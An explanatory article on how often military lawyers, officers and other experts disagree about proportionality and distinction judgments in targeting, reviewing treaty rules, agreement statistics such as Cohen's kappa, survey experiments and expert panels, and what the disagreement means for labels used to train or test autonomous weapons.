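# How much military lawyers disagree on proportionality and distinction judgments

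## The two rules and how agreement between experts is measured

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. Two of its rules settle most questions about whether a particular attack is lawful. Distinction limits attacks to fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Commanders apply both rules daily, often with a military lawyer at hand. It is surprisingly hard to find out how often two competent people would give the same answer about the same strike.

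Disagreement between experts matters to engineers as well as to lawyers. Engineers who want an autonomous weapon to respect the two rules need a set of answers to train it on or test it against, and experts are the obvious source. An expert label is an expert's verdict on a case, recorded for that purpose. The full set of labels is called the ground truth once somebody treats it as correct. If the lawyers split on a fifth of the strikes, a machine trained on their labels learns one side of the split or a mix of both, and the result will be scored as accurate when tested against the same labels.

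### What the two rules require

The standard wording is in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, in the edition published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Article 48 states the general rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

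Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". So a bridge that passes the test can later fail it because the front has moved.

The Protocol also sets defaults for cases of doubt. When in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is not in military use. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers these presumptions. The United States has never ratified the Protocol but has its own version. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* shows that the Pentagon's manual now directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected until the available information indicates otherwise.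 The manual treats that presumption as the starting point for a "good faith exercise of military judgment", so two officers can both act in good faith and still stop doubting at different points.

Article 51(5)(b) sets out the proportionality rule. It prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. If it later becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must be cancelled or suspended.

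The proportionality rule is difficult to apply because of the word "excessive". Henderson and Reece, in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, point out that the treaties leave key terms of the rule undefined and that judges have done little to explain them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law likewise finds no objective legal standard for how much harm is too much, but holds that the wording is clear enough for a criminal court to apply after the event. Comparing the number of deaths on each side does not settle whether the harm was excessive. *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, a 2025 Lieber Institute essay on the several meanings of proportionality, gives the example of an attack that kills six combatants and seven civilians, which the rule does not forbid on those numbers alone. The death of a major unit's commander could justify significant civilian harm, while the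 deaths of a few soldiers far from the front might justify none.

### The reasonable commander and the legal adviser

Because the law gives no number to apply, the test is how an imagined person would judge the attack. In 2000 a committee reported to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. In its report, which the ICTY published, the committee wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It added that commanders with different doctrine, combat experience or national histories would not always agree in close cases. It proposed using the values of the "reasonable military commander", and expected that in many cases such commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

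The reasonable commander standard judges an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available beforehand. The tribunal's judges applied a similar standard to Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. They asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected. A strike may therefore have been lawful even if it killed twenty people whose presence nobody could have known about, or unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody. For this reason, an expert who labels old strikes has to see the file as it stood before launch, without the casualty count.

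The expert also has to know which legal test to apply. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only where the harm is "clearly excessive" and the attacker knew it would be. A lawyer applying this criminal test can approve a strike that a colleague condemns under the ordinary rule, even though the two may not actually disagree.

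Even when the question is fixed, the standard allows more than one answer. The fullest record of specialists discussing this is *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report for the ICRC on a two-day meeting in Quebec in 2016. About 20 experts from 16 countries took part in a personal capacity, including serving military lawyers from Canada, Israel, Thailand and the United Kingdom, as well as professors and retired officers. Because the group was small and hand-picked, the meeting can show that some informed people hold a position, but not how common that position is.

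The experts disagreed on whether the standard is subjective or objective. One participant wanted to drop the words "military commander" because they came from criminal law, but several others wanted to keep them because the judgment belongs to someone with military training. They also discussed a hypothetical strike expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State group, two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, destroy a house and damage a nearby school. One expert felt there was no straight answer. Most were untroubled by this because they thought the law could work while leaving practitioners a margin of appreciation, and several thought two commanders could value things differently and both be reasonable. Some participants had put the same hypothetical to different militaries and received "radically different answers".

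If the law allows a range of answers, scoring against a ground truth with only one expert label per case counts the other lawful answers as errors.

A label could record either the legal adviser's judgment or the commander's. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to have legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders, but the commander makes the decision. In the US forces, the adviser is a judge advocate. Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel with targeting experience, mostly to do with the United States and Israel, and found that the two roles were less distinct in practice. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021), he reports commanders asking their lawyers "can we go ahead?", as if for permission. One senior Air Force lawyer felt "more like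 a chaplain than a lawyer". In one Afghan case, by contrast, a commander wanted to strike a convoy although the adviser had made it "crystal clear" that the strike should not go ahead; the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. Jones's interviews cover how advice works, so they can't show how often two advisers would have given the same advice.

His account shows why a log of past strikes is a poor source of legal verdicts. A lawyer who raises no objection has said only that the law permits the strike. The commander also considers tactics, policy and the rules of engagement, so a refusal may have nothing to do with law. Much of the advice is also hurried. By Jones's figures, roughly 85% of targets in the US-led campaign against Islamic State were dynamic, meaning that they came up at short notice. At one headquarters in Baghdad, the lawyers and other specialists who had to clear a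 strike each held a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. The commander authorized the strike once every paddle showed green, which sometimes took seconds. The color of a lawyer's paddle could serve as a rough label, but it doesn't reveal the lawyer's reasoning.

### Four places where two experts can part

A hypothetical strike illustrates how lawyers could disagree. A drone watches a two-storey house at the edge of a town. Men carry long crates into the ground floor, and an informant reports that an armed group keeps rockets there. A family of six lives upstairs. A mechanic who repairs the group's trucks sleeps in the yard. The commander wants to drop one bomb on the house and asks two lawyers, Adams and Baker, whether the strike would be lawful.

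They may disagree about what the rule means. Adams thinks that repairing the trucks is direct participation in hostilities, so the mechanic's death would not count as civilian harm. Baker thinks it is general support, so it would. More drone footage won't help, because they agree on what the man does. (Lawyers have plenty of other disputes of this kind, for instance over whether mental harm counts.)

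Adams and Baker may disagree about the facts. Both accept that a rocket store is a military objective, but Adams believes the informant and Baker thinks the crates hold irrigation pipe. The Protocol's presumption for houses applies if they are in doubt, but they have to judge for themselves whether they are.

Or they may agree that the rockets are there but expect different results. Adams forecasts two deaths, while Baker forecasts that the rockets will explode and kill everyone in the house. The military advantage is uncertain too, because the bomb might stop a month of rocket fire or the group might restock within a week. Militaries have formal methods for forecasting harm, but the advantage "may not always be easily gauged", as the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein writes in a passage quoted in the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality*.

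Suppose, finally, that Adams and Baker settle all of that, and both expect the strike to kill seven civilians and stop a month of rocket fire. Adams thinks the deaths would be terrible but not excessive, while Baker thinks they would be excessive. They now differ only in how they weigh the deaths against the military advantage. Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, hold that reasonable commanders will often differ in this way, even when the facts are relatively clear. The ICTY committee's list of open questions begins with the same problem of what relative values to assign to military advantage and civilian injury. The committee also asked what to include in the totals, over what span of time and space to measure, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops to spare civilians.

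These four kinds of disagreement call for different remedies. Better surveillance narrows disputes about facts, and better blast models narrow disputes about forecasts. A ruling or an agreed manual could settle what a term means, at least for the forces that adopt it. No comparable tool exists for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Training can bring people's judgments closer together, as the experts in Quebec thought it did, but that doesn't necessarily make the judgments more correct.

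A one-word verdict shows none of this, even when the lawyers agree. Both might reject the strike, Adams because she doubts that the crates hold rockets and Baker because seven deaths are too many. Their verdicts would count as perfect agreement, but if they then saw a clear photograph of a rocket, Adams would approve the strike and Baker would still reject it. A machine trained only on the word "reject" would have no basis for predicting either response.

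### Raw agreement, kappa, bias and noise

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how often two judges give the same verdict. This is raw agreement, and it runs high whenever most of the cases are easy. Suppose that Adams and Baker each review the same 100 strikes, separately, with these results:

| | Baker approves | Baker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams approves | 88 | 5 | 93 |
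| Adams rejects | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 88 + 2 = 90 strikes, so raw agreement is 90%. But each of them approves 93% of strikes, and two people who approved 93% at random would both approve 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of the strikes and both reject 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, so they would agree on about 87% by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the usual correction. It takes the agreement achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

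kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Adams and Baker's score is much closer to 0 because, as the table shows, they both objected to only two of the 12 strikes that at least one of them objected to.

Adams and Baker's agreement looks worse on the contested strikes. Suppose 80 of the 100 strikes were clear cases that nearly every qualified lawyer would approve, and both lawyers approved them. On the 20 contested strikes, they agreed ten times and disagreed ten times. Given how often each lawyer rejected strikes in that group, chance would have produced about 11 agreements, so all of their above-chance agreement across the 100 strikes came from the clear cases.

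Adding more easy files raises raw agreement further without resolving any disputes. If both lawyers approve another 900 strikes, raw agreement rises to 99%, but kappa moves only from 0.23 to 0.28. This is the main reason to distrust a percentage of agreement between experts, or between a machine and an expert, unless the difficulty of the cases is also reported.

Gisel observes that the examples in military manuals are usually obvious. For instance, bombing a whole village because of a single sniper is disproportionate, while striking an ammunition dump when a farmer is ploughing the next field is not. Another common example, a refugee camp where people knit socks for soldiers, may not be a proportionality case at all, since attacking the camp would arguably already break the rule of distinction. Experts would agree on nearly all test questions drawn from such manuals, but their answers would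 reveal little about how they would judge harder cases like the al-Baghdadi strike.

Kappa also has weaknesses. When rejections are rare, it depends on a few files. If two of the ten split strikes had become joint rejections, one from each side of the split, kappa would have doubled to 0.46. It also depends on the mix of cases. Two lawyers who agree on 90 strikes out of 100 but each approve only half of the 100 score 0.80. A kappa from one set of strikes therefore doesn't transfer to another, and it is best read beside the full table.

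Neither figure measures whether the experts are right, because their judgments can be biased as well as noisy. Noise is variation between experts' judgments of the same case that nothing in the case explains. Bias is a shared tendency to err in the same direction. Suppose the best possible forecast for a strike is six civilian deaths. Four analysts who forecast 2, 10, 4 and 8 are noisy, but their average is exactly right. Another four who forecast 1, 2, 2 and 3 would score better on agreement, even though all their forecasts are far too low.

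As far as their table shows, Adams and Baker are equally strict, since each rejected seven strikes, but they disagree about which strikes to reject. If Adams had rejected only two strikes and Baker had rejected those two and ten others, raw agreement would still be 90% and kappa would be similar, at 0.26. But the disagreement would then come from Baker being stricter, which joint training might reduce.

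The table would not show a bias that both experts share. Adding more lawyers and taking the majority verdict reduces noise, because individual quirks tend to cancel out, but it does not reduce bias if the new lawyers come from the same schools and the same service. A panel made up only of human rights lawyers or only of combat commanders, the ICTY committee's two examples, could share a bias and agree almost perfectly. An investigator can check forecasts of deaths for bias by comparing many of them with what happened and looking for a consistent gap. No such record exists for the weighing of lives against military advantage, so the most a researcher can do is ask differently composed panels about the same strike and see how much their answers differ.

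## Experiments: how experts judge the same hypothetical strike

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) compared how academics, military officers and laypeople judged the same hypothetical attacks. According to *Study Reveals*, a summary from the Israel Democracy Institute, the think tank where part of the team worked, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialize in law or in the morality of war, 234 officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. They all read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

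The academics represent people who write and teach about proportionality, while the officers come closer to the reasonable commander whose judgment the rule relies on. Neither group represents legal advisers, who are both lawyers and officers and handle these questions as part of their job.

### Sensitive to the facts, far apart on the number

The researchers applied three tests to the answers. Convergence means different experts give similar answers to the same case. Sensitivity means an expert's answer changes when a relevant fact changes, so that someone who would accept five civilian deaths to destroy a radar accepts at least as many to destroy a headquarters. Robustness means the answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the questions.

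Unlike the laypeople, the academics and the officers did well on sensitivity. Both expert groups also understood the principle in the abstract, but neither reached reasonable convergence. De Wijze and colleagues concluded that the rule gives civilians unreliable protection even when both sides try to follow it.

It may seem odd that people can understand a rule, react to the right facts and still end up far apart. An invented example shows how it happens. Suppose four lawyers each name the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept, first for an attack on a fuel depot and then for an attack on a command post that they all consider twice as valuable:

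| | Fuel depot | Command post |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 1 | 2 |
| Lawyer B | 4 | 8 |
| Lawyer C | 10 | 20 |
| Lawyer D | 40 | 80 |

All four lawyers double the number of deaths they would accept when the target's value doubles, so they are perfectly sensitive to that value. Yet D would accept forty times as many deaths as A for either target.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a public policy scholar on the team, gave the Israel Democracy Institute a similar account of the problem. He described a coefficient that converts military value into a number of permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. The team had hoped the experts would help find it, but they couldn't.

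He also called military value a matter of subjective judgment, which makes the spread harder to interpret. Lawyers A and B could use the same coefficient and still name different limits if B thought the command post four times as useful as A did. They would then disagree about the military advantage rather than how to weigh it against civilian deaths.

Lawyers whose limits differ widely can still agree about many strikes. All four lawyers in the table would approve a strike on the depot if they expected it to kill nobody and reject it if they expected it to kill fifty people, but at five deaths they would split two against two. How often advisers disagree in practice therefore depends on the share of real strikes whose expected deaths fall between the strictest limit and the most permissive one, which an experiment on limits can't measure. An air force that mostly bombs trucks in empty desert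 could go for months without such a strike, while one that fights in a city might face several in a day.

Some of the spread is related to nationality. The Institute reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers. Daniel Statman, the philosopher who helped lead the study, said Israeli officers were far less tolerant than their "international counterparts", but the only other officers in the sample were American.

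A consistent gap between two armies' judgments is more like bias than noise. Officers within a single army might well agree more closely than the pooled results suggest, but the army would still have no way to show that their typical judgment is the right one.

### What to do if experts cannot supply a number

Amichai Cohen, who directs the Institute's program on national security and democracy, accepts that experts and officers do not agree on the number. He proposes judging the process instead. An assessor would look at the steps the military took before deciding to attack, and at how it investigated the harm to civilians afterward. He thinks the purpose of the rule is to make protecting civilians one of the attacking army's own objectives.

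Cohen's proposal makes careless decisions easier to spot, because an outsider can check whether a staff confirmed the target, considered a smaller bomb or opened an inquiry. Two inspectors would probably agree about most of this. The Institute adds that such precautions have reduced civilian casualties even where the military saw no alternative to striking. But a staff that completes every step must still decide whether seven deaths are too many, and two careful commanders can reach opposite decisions.

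*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), the same team's philosophical follow-up to the experiment, argues that the wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance in real life. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character rather than from rules or consequences. On this view, one would ask whether the commander showed the care, honesty and restraint of a good commander, instead of looking for a correct number of deaths.

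That is a reasonable way to choose and educate officers, but it is much less useful for judging a particular strike, since two people of excellent character could disagree as much as lawyers A and D. Statman, who drafted part of the Israeli military's code of ethics and often lectures to its officers, similarly called the findings lacking as a practical guide but very important as an educational tool. An officer who learns that respected colleagues would draw the line in a very different place has at least a reason to ask for a second opinion.

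### How much a short scenario can test

An older dispute bears on how much two scenarios can show. In 2015 at least two online surveys were asking people whether hypothetical attacks were proportionate. Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen objected to them in Just Security's *Surveying Proportionality*. The surveys told respondents only the target and the civilian casualties, and let them answer only yes or no. Blank, Corn and Jensen argued that the only reasonable answer was "I need more information". A commander would also want to know whether troops were in contact with the enemy, which weapons were available, how civilians moved around the area at different hours and whether there would be another chance to strike.

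Janina Dill, who was circulating one of the surveys, answered in Just Security's *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think* that she had left the context out on purpose. If she had described the tactical situation and the choice of weapons, the answers would partly have reflected how people interpreted those details. She wanted to ask only how much loss of life a military end can justify once those details are settled. According to Dill, practitioners themselves often stress that this is not a technical military question.

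Dill's reasoning is sound within limits, and it applies to any experiment that tries to isolate how people weigh lives against military gain. But respondents fill in what the researcher leaves out. If one officer reads "command post" and imagines the headquarters of an offensive due tomorrow, while another imagines two lieutenants with a radio, their answers will differ, and the researcher will record a disagreement about the value of civilian life. A more detailed scenario would remove some of this disagreement but also give the officers more facts to dispute, so it isn't obvious whether short scenarios make experts look more or less divided than they are.

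Blank, Corn and Jensen also objected that the public lacks the experience to make these judgments. The later experiment partly supports this objection, since it was the laypeople who did badly on sensitivity. It gives less support to their alternative, which was to rely on the "expert, hard-earned judgment of military commanders", because the 234 officers also failed to converge.

### Israeli lawyers and the targeted killing plan

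The most detailed experiment on lawyers is older and covers a single kind of attack. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2016) surveyed 331 Israeli legal experts in June and July 2013. Half were law graduates studying for a master's degree at five universities. The other half were lawyers working in the public or private sector, recruited through 25 contacts who passed the questionnaire on to colleagues. The respondents knew how to apply a legal test but were not selected for experience in military targeting, so the sample can represent educated Israeli legal opinion at most.

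Each lawyer read one of 16 versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza and judged whether it was proportionate. The versions combined four aims with four levels of risk to other people. The aims ranged from punishing a past attack, through preventing a future one, to preventing a severe attack by killing senior operatives. At the highest risk level, the targets were in a car in an urban area and the plan did not mention the possibility of arrest. The second level added that arrest was not feasible. The third moved the car out of the urban area, and the fourth replaced the car with a motorcycle, which has less room for an uninvolved passenger.

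Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they could measure what each added fact did to the approval rate:

| Fact added to the plan | Change in approval, percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| The aim is preventive, not punitive | +20.0 | Yes |
| The attack to be prevented would be severe | −1.2 | No |
| The targets are senior operatives | +7.6 | No |
| Arrest is not feasible | +13.6 | Borderline |
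| The car is outside the urban area | +23.7 | Yes |
| The targets are on a motorcycle | +1.9 | No |

On the whole, the lawyers responded as the law requires, approving strikes more often when the aim was more valuable and when bystanders were safer. But the severity of the threatened attack made no measurable difference, even though proportionality weighs a strike's military advantage against the harm to civilians. The seniority of the targets made no significant difference either. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues found this surprising and thought that weak wording or the sample size might explain it. Only about 80 of the 331 lawyers saw each of the four aims, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

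The lawyers' politics made a larger difference than any single fact. Respondents placed themselves on a five-point scale from extreme right to extreme left, which in Israel largely tracks how hawkish or dovish a person is about the conflict with the Arabs. With the few people at either extreme left out, hawks judged a given plan proportionate 90.9% of the time, the center 78.1% and doves 52.1%. The gap of nearly 39 points between hawks and doves is about as large as the combined effect of the table's three safety-related changes.

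Those rates also give a rough estimate of how often two of these lawyers would agree about a typical plan. A randomly chosen hawk and dove would both approve it 0.909 × 0.521 = 47% of the time and both reject it 0.091 × 0.479 = 4% of the time, for about 52% agreement. Two hawks would agree about 83% of the time. Two doves would agree only 50% of the time, the lowest possible figure for two people with the same approval rate. Shared politics therefore does not by itself make lawyers agree. Hawks agree often because nearly all of them approve the plan, the same effect that inflates raw agreement when most files are easy.

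The facts changed hawks' and doves' judgments by similar amounts. The researchers had expected each camp to give more weight to the facts that suited it, but found no sign of this. Moving the car out of town made a plan look better to both camps, though the hawks had started much closer to approval. The four invented lawyers behave in much the same way, starting from very different positions and adjusting by similar amounts.

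There are reasons to be cautious about the 39-point gap. The researchers could assign plans at random but not political views, so even after they adjusted for age, gender and religiosity, something else that goes with dovishness, such as the kind of law a person practices, could account for part of the gap. They also expected facts to count for more and politics for less in a real operation with real consequences. And counterterrorism may be unusually political in Israel. On the other hand, PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes later experiments in which people on the left and right also differed over civilian casualties. The gap persisted even in an experiment conducted during the outbreak of the Israel-Hamas war in late 2023, when national solidarity was high. Participants' own moral values explained it better than loyalty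 to their party's line did.

### One plan under two legal tests

The Israeli experiment also shows how much a verdict depends on the question asked. Each lawyer answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, whether it would do so with the least possible infringement of human rights, and whether the balance between the gain and the expected infringement was adequate. They then rated the plan's overall proportionality from 1 to 6.

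The fourth question is closest to the rule in Additional Protocol I. The longer list reflects a 2006 Israeli Supreme Court decision on targeted killings, in which Justice Aharon Barak aligned the wartime rule with the fuller proportionality test of Israeli domestic law. When Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues counted only the fourth answer, the expected approval rate for an average plan was 75.9%. When they required a yes to all four questions, it fell to 45.2%. The expected approval rate on the overall rating was 80.3%.

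The same lawyers, reading the same plans, approved most of them under one test and fewer than half under the other. An Israeli lawyer applying the Court's test and a foreign colleague applying the Protocol's could therefore appear to disagree about a third of the strikes even if they agreed on every individual question.

The gap between hawks and doves was no smaller under the four-question test than under the single question, and if anything it was slightly larger. The researchers had expected the longer test to constrain the lawyers' judgment and leave less room for politics. The longer test also did not make the lawyers more responsive to the facts. This counts against the hope, which Cohen's focus on process might encourage, that more structure would be enough to bring lawyers into agreement.

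### Knowing how the strike turned out

Cohen also wanted to judge armies by how they investigate civilian harm after an attack, but an investigator knows the outcome, which the commander did not know when deciding to attack. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, studied how this knowledge affects the verdict. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the person who made it could not have known the result. Suppose two investigators receive the same file on a strike against a house. One reads that the upper floor was empty, and the other reads that a family died there. Neither outcome should count under the reasonable commander standard, so the investigators should reach the same verdict.

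In a vignette experiment, Broude and Levy asked laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience to judge short written cases. Knowing the outcome, especially that civilians were harmed, tended to change how participants judged the decision. Expertise reduced this effect somewhat but did not remove it. People who had made operational decisions may be less prone to it than legal experts.

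The comparison between the two kinds of expert is tentative, as Broude and Levy acknowledge. If it holds, it weakens the assumption that lawyers are the safest judges of past strikes. People who have ordered strikes have presumably seen good decisions end badly and bad ones end well. Lawyers who mostly see strikes in case files may have seen fewer bad decisions end well, because strikes that turn out to harm no civilians aren't investigated.

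Outcome bias can also produce agreement. Ten reviewers who know that a family died may all condemn the strike and so have a high kappa, while ten who read only the pre-launch file might split. High agreement among reviewers who have seen the casualty count could therefore reflect a shared error.

The same finding means that answers to a survey like Dill's can't serve as legal verdicts. Dill asked people to judge the results of attacks as spectators or as people under attack, because that is how most people encounter war. She said openly that she was not asking them to evaluate a commander's decision. That choice is defensible for a study of public legitimacy, but it deliberately collects the reaction that Broude and Levy treat as a mistake.

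### Army chaplains on legality and morality

Another survey, in February 2024, obtained usable answers from 283 US Army chaplains, including members of the National Guard and the Reserve. Lushenko and Carter (2024) described it for general readers in *US drone warfare faces questions of legitimacy, study of military chaplains shows*, and the full results appear in *Chaplains and the Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*. Chaplains advise commanders on morals rather than law, but they train in the law of armed conflict as well as the just war tradition. Their role is the closest in this literature to a legal adviser's, though they don't clear strikes and most are primarily clergy.

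The chaplains did not judge a particular attack. They read a sentence or two about a policy. Under one version, commanders approved drone strikes only when they were nearly certain that no civilians would be hurt. Under the other they needed only reasonable certainty, which allowed for some casualties. The strikes took place either in a war zone where the United Nations had sanctioned the operation and US troops were on the ground, or in a place where neither was true. A comparison group read only that the United States had used drones against terrorists since 2001. Everyone then rated how rightful and how legal the strikes were, from 1 to 5. Against the comparison group, the average ratings changed as follows:

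| Policy | Rightful | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Near certainty, recognized war zone | +7.3% | +7.2% |
| Reasonable certainty, recognized war zone | −5.9% | −1.8% |
| Near certainty, elsewhere | −7.8% | about −20% |
| Reasonable certainty, elsewhere | −18.2% | about −20% |

The chaplains rated strikes outside recognized war zones as less legal, by the same amount whether or not commanders took great care to spare civilians. They were responding to the location, which is sensible because the law also governs when a state may use force on another state's territory. But that is a separate question from proportionality, so someone may call a strike "illegal" without objecting to the expected civilian harm.

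Approval is just as ambiguous. The chaplains rated tightly controlled strikes in war zones the most legal and rightful of the four policies, yet supported them less than those ratings would suggest. For this policy, the correlation between perceived legality and support was about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some chaplains evidently thought a practice could be lawful but unwise. Anyone who wants a legal judgment has to ask for one explicitly and specify which rule it concerns.

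The published averages also don't show how much the chaplains disagreed with one another about the same policy. A mean rating of 3 could result from everyone choosing 3 or from an even split between 1 and 5.

### Distinction: who is in the picture

All of these experiments assume the target is lawful. Far fewer researchers have tested distinction, and those who have mostly studied whether people recognize what they see.

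Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, in *What I don't know can hurt you* (2024), came closest to the legal rule. In five experiments with 2,204 participants, they described a military pilot who must decide whether to bomb a dangerous enemy target when doing so would also kill a bystander. Few participants endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian. More than twice as many endorsed it when the bystander was unidentified. This seems to be because people assume an unidentified person in a war zone is an enemy, according to *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024), a Scimex news release on the study.

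That reverses the Protocol's presumption of civilian status. The participants did not take part as military or legal experts, so legal advisers may do much better. If they don't, the error would also affect proportionality judgments, because an adviser who takes an unidentified person for a fighter leaves that person out of the count of civilian deaths. Two advisers could then apply the same standard of excessiveness and reach opposite verdicts because one of them had counted three unidentified people as fighters.

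Much of the recent work is about how machines change what people see. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran simulated battlefield scenes in 2024 in which participants chose whether to shoot. Only some participants used software that marks objects on a screen as a person, a vehicle or a building. The software made no significant difference to their choices, at least in simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes. This result doesn't cover unclear figures seen from a great height, which are the cases people disagree about.

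*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed a target identification task. Each cadet identified the target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries, the cadets were less inclined to follow the advice too readily or to dismiss it without good reason. The cadets will become officers, but they were students in an introductory course on international relations. The task also had a correct answer, and skill at recognizing trucks would not settle Adams and Baker's dispute over the mechanic.

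Shiri Krebs, a law professor at Deakin University in Australia, studies the link between images and legal judgment. Her *Above the law* (2023) examined how the view from the air shapes military fact-finding and the way people then apply the law of armed conflict. She has since run a series of experiments with hypothetical military scenarios in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to *Through the Drone Looking Glass* (2025), Leiden University's notice of a lecture she gave that April. The experiments vary whether people see drone images or receive the same kind of information in another form, an algorithm's level of certainty, whether the conclusion came from a human or an algorithm, and whether a human or an autonomous system carries out the task.

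The notice describes the design but does not include the promised findings. The first comparison matters most for agreement between lawyers. If a drone image makes people more confident than a written report with the same content, an adviser who watched the feed and one who read the summary may disagree for a reason neither would think to mention. A researcher who wants to compare legal judgments would have to show everyone the same material in the same form, but the study would then not show how advisers differ when they aren't all looking at the same screen, as often happens in a real headquarters.

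### The missing experiment on legal advisers

None of these experiments measures agreement among serving legal advisers, and no published experiment appears to. Difficulty reaching them is probably not the whole explanation. US Army chaplains answered a survey about drone strikes, and Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, ran an experiment on trust in artificial intelligence with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Judge advocates work in the same institutions and might be no harder to reach. Their employers may be less eager to learn the result, since opposing counsel could use a published disagreement rate, but that is a guess.

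In a simple experiment, researchers would give, say, thirty advisers the same fifty files, without casualty counts from after the strikes, and tell them which legal test to apply. The advisers would record separately whether the target was lawful, what harm and what advantage they expected, and whether the harm was excessive. A few weeks later, they would judge some of the files again to show how often they contradict their own earlier verdicts, a kind of inconsistency that no change in the law would remove. The Israeli experiment could not measure this because each lawyer judged only one plan.

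The closest thing to such a measurement comes from military planning. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models plan operations, and it checked whether human experts would grade the models' work alike. Four planners with professional military education credentials independently graded ten briefs on nineteen items each. Their agreement was 0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two judges, and agreement between pairs of planners ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. They split two against two on 26 of the 190 items.

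The panel had only four people, and they were not applying the law. But they had the same information and answered narrow questions about documents in front of them, with nobody's life at stake. It would be surprising if lawyers agreed much more closely on whether a number of deaths is excessive, unless most of their cases were easy. Still, 0.42 does not predict the figure for legal advisers, who would be judging a different mix of cases.

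Reversed wording caused part of the planners' disagreement, according to their notes. They agreed well on items that described something a good plan should contain, but less on items that described a mistake, where a "pass" meant that the mistake was present. Thirteen other items ran the opposite way from the rest, and the makers had to correct them before grading any models. A question such as "Is the expected harm not excessive?" could similarly reduce agreement among a panel of lawyers.

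## Expert panels: where lawyers read the rules differently

In a few panels, serving legal advisers have worked through the same cases together. The most useful panel met at the US Naval War College and revived a method of legal analysis from 1901 that uses invented "situations". *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka* (Schmitt, 2024) sets out eight of these situations with the group's answers.

The group included judge advocates from the United States, uniformed legal advisers from Israel, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and academics who write about targeting. The uniformed lawyers had long experience of advising on strikes, and some had served at each level of command that makes targeting decisions. They are closer than anyone in the experiments to the people whose agreement matters here. But the organizers hand-picked the group from only four countries, and everyone took part in a personal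 capacity, so their reasoning can't represent that of Indian or Chinese advisers, or even the official views of their own governments.

The group did not produce a tally either. Schmitt, who directed the project, describes the analysis as his sense of the group's "general approach". He warns that the participants, himself included, did not agree with every conclusion, and that one or more sometimes dissented from the consensus. On four questions he reports that most participants, or a majority, took one side, but he never gives a number.

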